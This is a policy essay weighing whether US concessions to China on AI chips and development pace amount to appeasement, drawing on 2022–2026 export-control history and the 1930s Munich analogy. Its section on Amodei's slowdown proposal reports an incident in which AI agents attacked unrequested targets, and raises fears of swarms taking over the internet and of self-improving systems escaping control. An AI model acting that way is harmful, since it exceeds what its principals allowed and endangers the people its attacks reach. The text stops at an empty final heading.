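# The appeasement objection to accommodating China on advanced AI

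## The dispute over accommodating China on AI

The appeasement objection is an argument against American policies that make concessions to China on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics say that a concession, such as a sale of chips or an agreed limit on what both countries build, emboldens an authoritarian rival, gives up a lead the United States could not regain, and repeats the mistakes Britain and France made with Hitler's Germany in the 1930s. Advocates of restraint answer that the two countries are frightening each other into a race, and that the comparison with Germany is misleading. Both sides have had much to argue about because American policy has tightened, loosened and tightened again since 2022.

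### Chips, compute and national power

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies need compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply, both to train these models on vast datasets and to run them for users, which engineers call inference. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, as Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*; foreign partners, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the machines that the factories need. China's own factories cannot make as many advanced chips as its AI companies want. The American government exploits that weakness through export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced chips or chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. Chinese companies can still use chips outside China by renting time on them in countries such as Singapore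 or Malaysia. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

American and Chinese leaders regard chips and AI as critical to economic competitiveness, national security and global leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). American hawks stress the military uses. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that sales of a powerful Nvidia chip would help China with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and surveillance (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026).

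A newer reason for concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading American developers, have begun using their best models to train the next ones. Researchers and industry experts believe that the first company to master this process could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. If they are right, a modest lead could become permanent, and a mistaken concession would do far more harm than in an ordinary trade dispute. But the companies also fear losing control of such systems. The two governments share this danger, which gives them a reason to bargain even if they neither like nor trust each other.

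### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

Most of the American decisions below came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just under the limits on sales to China. Its H200 chip is far more powerful.

- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first broad controls, which restricted China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses.
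- Summer 2025: The Trump administration, which had banned sales of the H20 to China in April, reversed itself in July and allowed them.
- September and October 2025: The United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China replied with sweeping controls on rare earths (metals that many high-technology industries need), and both governments then shelved these measures under a trade truce, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts.
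- December 2025: President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect, replacing a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each case.
- May 2026: Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing, where the two agreed to begin talks on AI safety.
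- July 2026: Members of Congress moved three bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill, and the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported.
- September 2026: Xi paid a return visit to Washington, and the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other about AI.
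- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January, according to the Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: The bureau released a rule, in force three days later, that requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out.
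- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, and left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- 3 December 2026: Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the three chip bills needed to enter the final defence package, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported.

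The AI Overwatch Act would ban American companies, for at least 18 months, from selling China any chip of Nvidia's Blackwell class, which is one generation beyond the H200. The Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that firms such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell there. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit advanced chips sent abroad with some means of tracking them. When Eastland wrote, Congress had not yet passed the defence package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Nvidia had already stopped selling the H200 to China by then.

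These events do not show a settled US choice between firmness and accommodation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department introduced the rule on data centres, while Trump, according to CNA, put off tougher limits on chips. He told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." The week before, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia exports. Concessions and pressure often came within days of each other, so this period is not a clean test of the effects of either.

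### From appeasement to accommodation

Appeasement was once respectable, both as a term and as a policy. In a 1976 essay on British foreign policy between 1865 and 1939, the historian Paul Kennedy defined it as settling international quarrels by "admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise", to avoid a war that would be expensive, bloody and possibly very dangerous. On that definition, a state can appease from strength or weakness, and the policy can succeed.

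The word "appeasement" fell into disrepute after the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He seized most of the rest within six months. Since then, people have mostly used the word to criticize concessions that feed further demands. But Winston Churchill, the best-known opponent of the Munich policy, told the House of Commons in December 1950 that appeasement could be good or bad depending on the circumstances. He called it futile when it came from weakness and fear, and magnanimous when it came from strength.

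If the word "appeasement" implies failure, as it has since 1938, then calling a chip sale appeasement assumes what is in dispute, namely that the sale will lead China to ask for more. The neutral term used here is "accommodation", meaning any policy that gives a rival something it wants, or forgoes an advantage over it, to reduce conflict or shared danger. Whether a particular accommodation is also appeasement in this sense depends on what follows from it.

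Accommodation covers a wide range of acts. Trump's decision to hold back tougher chip limits before his trip was a small concession. He could reverse it in a day, and China had promised nothing specific in public in return. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, proposed a much larger step. He told the Los Angeles Times that the United States should press for a verifiable international regime in which each country monitors the other, so that neither builds machines that improve themselves. Both countries would forgo a possible advantage under such a regime, and inspectors could check whether China was complying.

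The H200 decision is a borderline case under the definition. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended it by arguing that Chinese AI systems running on American chips would leave the United States with leverage, whereas a ban would push China to build its own. That is an argument about gaining advantage, and someone could accept it while believing the worst about Chinese intentions. But the decision made available to China a chip that the American government had until then withheld, and critics of accommodation attack it in the same terms as any other concession. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that supplying such chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against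 China* (2026).

### Two readings of China

The dispute over particular concessions stems from a disagreement about why China behaves as it does. One possible explanation is a security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950 for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. On this account, the United States withholds advanced chips because it fears what the Chinese military might do with them. Chinese leaders see this as an attempt to keep their country weak, and spend heavily on a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. American officials take the spending as proof of a drive for dominance and tighten the controls, which confirms the Chinese leaders' suspicion.

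The account holds only if both governments are driven mainly by fear. A security-seeking state would accept the present balance if it felt safe, while a revisionist state, which theorists also call greedy, wants to change the present order even when it is safe. Reassurance can work on a security-seeking state because it reduces the fear that drives it, but it does not change a revisionist state's aims and may make them easier to pursue. A government can have both motives at once, and Chinese leaders have to guess at American motives just as American leaders have to guess at theirs.

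Hawks believe that China seeks dominance and would keep seeking it no matter how safe it felt. In their view, concessions strengthen China and encourage its leaders to expect more. Firmness restrains those leaders by making it harder and riskier to press for more, and by showing them that doing so would not be worthwhile.

On the restraint reading, China acts largely from fear of American dominance. Pressure confirms that fear and makes China race, so a policy meant to keep the United States safe leaves it facing a more capable and more hostile rival. Reciprocal restraint, in which each side gives something up and can check that the other has too, can calm the fear.

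Both readings can draw on the same facts. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concludes that American and allied controls have clearly accelerated China's push to make its own chips, as the restraint reading predicts. But it also calls that push long-standing, and Esposito and Sergi trace China's plan to become a global centre of AI innovation by 2030 back to 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. A hawk can fairly say that China's ambition came before the controls, though an advocate of restraint can reply that wanting to be good at AI is very different from wanting to dominate other countries with it.

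China's conduct in November 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Its commerce ministry responded to the rule on data centres by threatening countermeasures. Two days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should manage their differences and prevent escalation. Xi had gone to the airport to meet him, which he had never before done for a foreign leader. A hawk would conclude that firmness works, since Xi responded warmly after the United States tightened its controls. An advocate of restraint would conclude that China wants stability and threatens only when pressed. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile and wait for the next American move. That description could fit either a frightened state or an ambitious one biding its time.

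Statements of intent do little to show whether China is seeking security, as the restraint reading holds, or is a revisionist power, as the hawkish reading holds. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson has accused the United States of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", words that a security-seeking government might mean sincerely and a revisionist one would find useful. To judge whether a given concession is appeasement, one has to find things that China would do under one reading but not the other.

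## Breaking the charge into claims that can be checked

American hawks made their fullest case in the winter of 2025–26, after Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. People who had served presidents of both parties joined them. Most of their arguments concerned the power the chips would give China, which is only part of what "appeasement" implies, so anyone testing the charge has to separate its parts.

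### The hawks' case against selling chips

In the 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay "No Substitute for Victory", Matt Pottinger and the former congressman Mike Gallagher argued that the United States should aim to win its competition with China, not merely manage it. In December 2025, Pottinger wrote a New York Times article about the H200 chip with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (Buchanan and Pottinger 2025) argued that chips were China's weak point and that selling it the H200 would give it what it most lacked. Trump administration officials had testified that China would make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Taiwan, the United States and other democracies would make more than ten million far better ones. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, and the Chinese chipmaker Huawei did not expect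 to match it before the end of 2027.

Pottinger went further before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day after the administration issued the rule allowing the sales. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he asked members to imagine a debate over whether to sell China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. He thought the H200 sales were comparable because, in his view, AI will determine which countries lead in almost every other technology, military or commercial.

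Much of Pottinger's testimony answers people who favour the sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had claimed that China was only "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger replied that China's own engineers disagreed, citing a leading scientist at Alibaba who four days earlier had put the chance of the world's top AI company being Chinese within five years at 20 per cent or less. The White House had argued that sales would make China "addicted" to American chips and so slow its own industry. Pottinger called this fantasy, because the Chinese government had just set aside nearly $70 billion for its chipmakers, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, and a vice-chairman of the industry's national association had said that imports were meant to help China catch up and eventually, perhaps, lead.

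Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that selling China three million H200s in a year would at least triple the computing power it could add at home. He thought sales on that scale were possible. He also thought withholding only the newest chips would not be enough, because companies can train the most advanced models by linking large numbers of weaker chips in a data centre. With chips to spare, China could also build data centres abroad to compete with American ones.

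Both Democrats and conservatives objected to selling AI chips to China. In *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed, eight Democratic senators said that "gifting" the chips to Beijing would squander America's main advantage in AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) asked why a president would give such an advantage to an adversary. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Pottinger's hearing that denying adversaries computing power was a matter of national security, then said he had copied that line word for word from the Trump administration.

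Neither Pottinger's testimony nor his article with Buchanan uses the word "appeasement" or mentions the Munich agreement or Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed it. Nor do the senators or the Council on Foreign Relations' experts. Their comparisons tend to come from the Cold War. Pottinger recalled Ronald Reagan's research on missile defence, while West (2026), in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, and Alperovitch both drew comparisons with the moon race. These hawks use the comparisons to warn against arming a rival. Calling the sale appeasement adds a claim about how the rival will respond, which most of them do not make.

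### Five claims in one word

The full charge of appeasement combines five claims:

1. China is a revisionist state, which would press for more even if it felt safe.
2. The concession makes China more powerful relative to the United States.
3. Chinese leaders will take the concession as weakness, and so expect or demand more.
4. The United States cannot win back what it gives up.
5. A firmer policy was available and would have worked better.

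The hawks offer the least evidence for their claim that China is revisionist. Buchanan and Pottinger recall that Li Keqiang, then China's premier, told Trump in 2017 that China would come to dominate all technologies and that America would export little more than soybeans and corn. They also describe a pattern in solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications, where China imported Western technology until its own production caught up and then cut out the American companies. This is fair evidence that Chinese leaders want to dominate these industries, but weaker evidence of revisionism, because a government that feared an embargo would also want to replace its foreign suppliers.

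The hawks have figures for chips, but they still need to show that chips turn into national power. According to MeriTalk, Cass told the committee that a country's total computing power is quickly becoming its technological capability for both economic and military purposes. Bauschard (2026) doubts this in *The Race to What?*, asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should suddenly count for so little. Both could be right at different times, because computing power will matter more as AI systems do more of the work.

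The belief that a loss would be permanent rests on recursive self-improvement. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opened the January hearing by saying that in this race "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once against smuggling and copying. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Anthropic assumed the contest would be decided within about two years. If the contest lasts for decades, a concession in 2026 matters less.

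Critics most often leave out the comparison with a firmer policy. They need it because refusing a concession has drawbacks too, so showing that the concession helps China is not enough. Pottinger does describe an alternative, in which Congress would ban the sales, close the loopholes through which China buys or rents computing power, and press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking tools. According to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, the administration still answered that a ban would spur on China's own chipmakers. The Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column sceptical of the hawks, similarly argues that when Chinese developers rented American chips in data centres abroad, their business went to those centres instead of China's own chip factories.

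A refusal may also provoke retaliation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington has to be careful now that Beijing can restrict rare earths, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. A hawk can accept all this and still prefer a ban, but then has to argue that its benefits outweigh its harms.

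### Losing power and looking weak

Critics often fail to separate the claim that a concession strengthens China from the claim that it emboldens China, though either could be true without the other. A concession emboldens a rival if it leads the rival to expect more concessions and so to demand or risk more. In August 2025, after the H20 decision, the risk-analysis firm RANE (2025) made both claims in one sentence, writing that Trump's preference for trade over technology could let China close the gap in AI and would "embolden Beijing to seek relaxed export controls".

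Michael Horowitz, another of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts, thought in December 2025 that China might reject the H200, as it had the H20, and then demand Blackwell chips. In that case China would gain no computing power, but its leaders would have learned to ask for more. His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu wrote that by imposing controls and then relaxing them, the United States taught China that it will back down, so future controls will carry less weight. She objects to the reversal. If American companies had been free to sell the H200 all along, China would have learned nothing from the sales about whether Washington gives way.

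Smuggled chips add as much to China's computing power as the same chips sold openly by Nvidia, but Chinese leaders learn little from them about what the American government will concede. They may learn little about American resolve even from an open sale, depending on why they think it happened. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security* blamed the H200 decision on lobbying by Huang. If Chinese leaders saw it the same way, they would conclude that Nvidia has influence in Washington, not that Chinese threats work there.

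The two dangers call for different remedies. The January rule limited China to half the number of chips sold to American customers and required an outside laboratory to test what each chip could do. Such a limit reduces the power China gains, but it doesn't change what Chinese leaders infer from the decision to sell. If the worry is that the United States looks weak, it could insist on something in return or make its offer when nobody is threatening it, though neither step would make the chips less powerful.

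Analysts can check whether China has gained power by counting chips and comparing models, but to check whether it has grown bolder, they have to look at what it demands next and whether it would have demanded the same without the accommodation.

A gain in power can lead China to make new demands even if nobody in Beijing thinks the United States is weak. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. China might sincerely accept a settlement in 2026 and then, after five years of adding computing power, see no reason to keep it.

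A concession deserves to be called appeasement if China is revisionist, the concession makes China stronger or bolder, and a firmer policy would have worked better. The mistake is more serious if the United States cannot recover what it gave up, but the charge does not depend on this. A security-seeking China might also ask for more after a concession, but its demands should stop once it feels safe, and the concession would then have succeeded.

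### Sorting concessions by their terms

Four questions about a concession's terms help show which of these claims is in doubt. The first is whether China gives something in return. If it does, its leaders have less reason to think that the United States simply backed down. The second is whether the United States can withdraw the concession. If it can, it can correct a mistake, and the threat of withdrawal gives China a reason to behave. The third is whether the United States can check that China is complying. If it can't, China may gain power unnoticed. The fourth is whether the concession transfers chips, tools or knowledge that China can keep using no matter what it does later.

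The table applies these questions to five kinds of concession. Each is appeasement only if China is revisionist and a firmer policy would have been better. The last column lists what else must be true.

| Concession | Does China give something in return? | Can the US withdraw it? | Can the US check compliance? | Does it transfer capability? | What else must be true for it to be appeasement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
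| Chip sales | Buyers pay, but the Chinese government promises nothing | Future sales, yes; delivered chips, no | Poorly | Yes | The chips add materially to China's power, or the sale leads China to demand better ones |
| One-sided slowdown | No | Yes, though the lost months are gone | There is no Chinese promise to check | No, but it may narrow the lead | China gains ground while the US slows, or takes the slowdown as a retreat |
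| Verified mutual limits | Yes | Yes; either side can leave | Yes, if inspection works | No | China cheats undetected, or gains more from the limits than the US does and then leaves, or takes American agreement as weakness |
| Talks and incident channels | Yes, in kind | Yes, at once | In part; a government may hide an incident | Hardly any | China takes the willingness to talk as weakness |
| Acceptance of parity | Only if China also stops seeking a lead | With difficulty, once China has caught up | Poorly; "parity" has no agreed measure | No, but the US gives up an advantage it has | China uses equality as a step towards dominance, or takes the offer as a sign of decline |

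Chip sales do worst on these questions. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, told the January hearing that the rule relied on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers. An incident channel does best. The summit of September 2026 produced little on AI except a channel for flagging incidents, and chip controls were not on the agenda, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*. Such a channel gives China almost nothing it could use against the United States, so a critic who calls it appeasement has to rely entirely on the claim that it emboldens China.

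Verified mutual limits are harder to classify because much depends on where the limits are set. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China to a mutual deal, which combines pressure with restraint. If he is right about China, limits that preserved the American lead would be safe for the United States but impossible to negotiate. Limits that China would sign might amount to accepting parity, and a critic could then bring the more serious charge in the table's last row.

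### A slowdown that critics called a gift

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development and tightening controls on China (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun and, he thought, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

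Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Companies would keep training models throughout.

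He did not want China to benefit from the delay. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He called on the United States to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. He also wanted to stop unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

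None of this protected Amodei from the charge of helping China. Trump said that calls for his administration to slow AI down were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. In UnHerd, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone builds on. He thought Amodei's plan threatened both. In his view, its inspections and recalls could not work for models that people had already downloaded, so the plan would hold back American open-weight models when China's were already ahead. People had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

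Other critics thought Amodei was too hostile to China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War and noted that he had just told CBS News he held "a hawkish position on China". Falcucci, in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepted that the export controls might be sound but thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after language like Amodei's.

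The plan's slowdown accommodates China, and its tighter controls do the opposite. Whether the whole plan is appeasement depends on the five claims. On China's aims, Amodei sides with the hawks. In July 2026 he had said his main concern was that authoritarian governments might use superior AI to achieve "permanent military superiority", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

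There is little reason to think that Chinese leaders would see the plan as a sign of weakness. Beijing had not forced the slowdown, and Amodei justified it by the danger of the technology. An editorial in the Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, which suggests that the newspaper did not see the plan as a concession.

The claim about power is harder to settle. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American development. On these figures, copying, distillation, smuggling and published ideas cut China's lag by about half. If American companies kept building models but released them later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hold or even widen. If American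 companies instead limited the computing power they used, or their use of AI to do AI research, they would probably lose only part of their lead.

Amodei's plan is closer to the second case, because he wants capabilities themselves to improve more slowly. But he would also stop some of the copying and smuggling that help China keep up. The effect on the lead depends on whether those controls slow China as much as the pacing slows the United States. Neither Leavy, in arguing about open-weight models, nor Trump, in his outburst, answers that question. ChinaTalk's estimates partly support Amodei, though they would be misleading if Chinese companies learned to advance without American models to follow.

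Trump's policy was firmer than Amodei's on the pace of American development but softer on chips. NDTV notes that Trump had also held back from harsher measures against smuggling in South-East Asia. A hawk could propose a policy firmer than either, with no slowdown and no chips for China. That would be better for the United States only if Amodei is wrong about the danger or his critics have another way to deal with it. An AI system that escaped human control in California would harm Americans even if the United States were ahead of China.

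Leavy's fear for American open-weight models may be justified, but it is about market share and influence in the developing world, which regulation could reduce even if China wanted nothing from the United States. Only his claim that the plan would make America lose its lead is part of the charge of appeasement, and on present estimates that claim is probably wrong.

Amodei held to his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, which called for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic had argued in May that a large American lead would help it to engage Chinese experts on safety. Salib's argument suggests that such a lead would make a binding agreement harder to reach, since China would be giving up its chance to catch up. If Salib is right, an American government that followed Amodei's plan would at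 some point have to choose between keeping its lead and getting an agreement.

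## Checking the comparison with the 1930s

Most hawks who attacked the H200 sales did not cite Munich, but the word "appeasement" still gets its force from what happened there. Britain's dealings with Hitler are the standard example of appeasement failing, so if the five claims in the charge hold anywhere, they should hold there. Historians readily accept some of these claims but still dispute others.

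### What Britain conceded

In June 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a surface fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's own, and submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. Britain and France protested but took no action. Hitler annexed Austria two years later. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let him take the Sudetenland, the border areas of Czechoslovakia where most people spoke German and where the Czechs had built their fortifications. Hitler had called it his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 his army marched into Prague. Britain then guaranteed Poland's independence, and declared war when Germany invaded Poland that September.

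These concessions differed in kind. The naval agreement set a negotiated limit, which Hitler renounced in April 1939. In the Rhineland, Britain gave up nothing it held, but declined to fight over a remilitarisation Hitler had already carried out. At Munich, it agreed to hand over real defences that belonged to Czechoslovakia.

Until Germany seized Prague, people could see Hitler's demands as grievances about an unfair peace treaty or about Germans living under foreign rule. Even Churchill accepted the occupation of the Rhineland once it had happened, as Peden recounts in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, and in December 1937 he was still willing to consider giving Germany colonies. No such grievance could explain the seizure of Prague, because most of the people it brought under German rule were Czechs. The seizure settled whether Germany was revisionist, but only after Britain had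 made its concessions.

### Misjudgement or a bid for time

The older view is that Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. *Guilty Men*, a 1940 polemic by three journalists, accused him of trusting Hitler and failing to rearm. Churchill gave the view lasting authority in his history of the war, where he claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union together could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938.

The political scientists Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue instead that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent war permanently. They distinguish three purposes of appeasement: settling a rival's grievances, pacifying a lesser enemy in order to face a greater one, and gaining time to arm and find allies. They say Britain was mainly trying to gain time, because its leaders believed that the military balance had tipped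 towards Germany by the Rhineland crisis and that British rearmament would tip it back by the end of the decade.

There is good evidence for this. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda 2022) points out that Chamberlain wrote about the need to build up British arms in private letters to his sisters as well as talking about it in public, so he was probably not saying it just to answer his critics. His government also ordered the aircraft with which Britain won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

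But gaining time helps only if one's own side uses it better than the enemy does, and Pischedda shows that Britain didn't. He cites an index of military, industrial and demographic strength, in which Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5 to 13 per cent. Britain and France together were ahead of Germany in 1934 and well behind it in 1939. In the eleven months after Munich, the Royal Air Force nearly doubled its aircraft, but the German air force nearly tripled its own. Germany also took over Czechoslovakia's weapons, raw materials and arms industry without a fight.

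Pischedda's explanation is what psychologists call competition neglect, in which people focus on their own abilities and forget to allow for what their competitors are doing. British ministers tended to ask whether Britain would be stronger in two years' time, when they should have asked whether it would be stronger relative to Germany. The question they asked was easier and had a more comforting answer.

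The historian Tim Bouverie doubts that Chamberlain was buying time. In *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?* (2019), he says that when Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax and other ministers urged faster rearmament after Munich, Chamberlain refused because he believed he had brought back peace. *When states appease* (2014) adds a domestic motive. Chamberlain's party and voters wanted money spent at home, and appeasement let him reduce the danger from Germany without disappointing them. Chamberlain probably had several motives, and hoped for a lasting peace while rearming in case he didn't get one.

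The dispute matters for AI policy because the two accounts lead to different lessons. If Chamberlain misread Hitler, the lesson for Americans is to be careful about trusting what Chinese leaders say they want. If he was buying time and Britain fell further behind Germany anyway, then a government with no illusions about its rival can make the same mistake. Someone might defend the trade truce because it gives American companies time to find rare earths outside China, or a slowdown because it gives researchers time to make AI systems safe. They also need to ask what China will do with that time.

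### Whether firmness would have worked better

The claim that a firmer policy was available is the hardest of the five to settle, even for Munich. The historian Williamson Murray, on whom Pischedda draws, thinks Britain and France should have fought in 1938. The Czechs would have fought from mountains and fortifications, and Germany had barely begun its own defences in the west, where French divisions outnumbered German ones by five to one. A year later the ratio was two and a half to one, and Germany had six armoured divisions instead of three. German bombers could not have done much damage to Britain in 1938, because their escorting fighters lacked the range to reach it without bases in France or Belgium. Murray concludes that the Nazi regime would have collapsed with far less loss than in the war that began in 1939.

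Others are less sure that Britain had a good alternative. According to Peden, Andrew Stedman examined alliances, collective security through the League of Nations and faster rearmament, and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler. John Charmley argued that if the government had followed Churchill's advice on the air force, it would have had more aircraft by 1940, but obsolete ones. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Stedman asks whether firmness would have prevented a war and Murray asks whether Britain would have won an earlier war with fewer losses.

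The choice over chips differs from both in a way that helps the hawks. Refusing a concession in September 1938 would probably have meant a European war within days, while refusing to license sales of the H200 in December 2025 carried some risk that China would retaliate through its rare earth exports. Chamberlain therefore had a much better excuse for conceding than an American president does. But Murray's case for an early war doesn't support firmness towards China, because a war between two nuclear powers would be a disaster whenever it began.

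### Munich in American argument

Politicians usually invoke Munich without going into this much detail. According to the defence scholar Jeffrey Record, Munich has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than any other event. He thinks appeasement failed because Hitler could be neither satisfied nor deterred, and that no American enemy since has matched his combination of aims, power and willingness to take risks. Presidents who see another Hitler in a lesser enemy overstate the threat, and then use force where deterrence or negotiation would have served them better. The comparison has also become a routine insult. Senator Ted Cruz called the nuclear deal with Iran "the worst betrayal since Munich", as The New Republic recalled. Walt (2024), in *Appeasement Is Underrated*, calls citing Chamberlain as a reason to reject diplomacy a "willfully ignorant use of history".

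Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) explains how such comparisons go wrong. Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. He found that President Johnson's advisers used history in private to work out what to do, and not only to justify what they had already decided. Comparisons helped them define the situation, judge the stakes, find a policy, and estimate whether it would succeed, whether it was morally right and what might go wrong. They concluded from Munich that the stakes were enormous, and from the Korean War that the United States could save South Vietnam if it took care not to bring China into the war. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide, but he failed to persuade them.

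Khong thinks they chose badly because people tend to take the first past event that comes to mind, usually a dramatic one from their own lifetime that resembles the present on the surface. People then interpret new facts to fit the comparison, and they hold on to it even when the facts stop fitting. Anyone who calls a chip sale another Munich treats China as an aggressor, assumes the highest stakes and rules out a bargain before looking at evidence of what China wants. Pottinger's comparison with nuclear submarines and Alperovitch's with the moon race deserve the same suspicion, since both depend on AI mattering as much as those technologies did.

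Khong and Record show that leaders often misuse the Munich analogy. They don't show that it misleads in this case, and a hawk may fairly ask why China is different from Nazi Germany.

### A concession that worked

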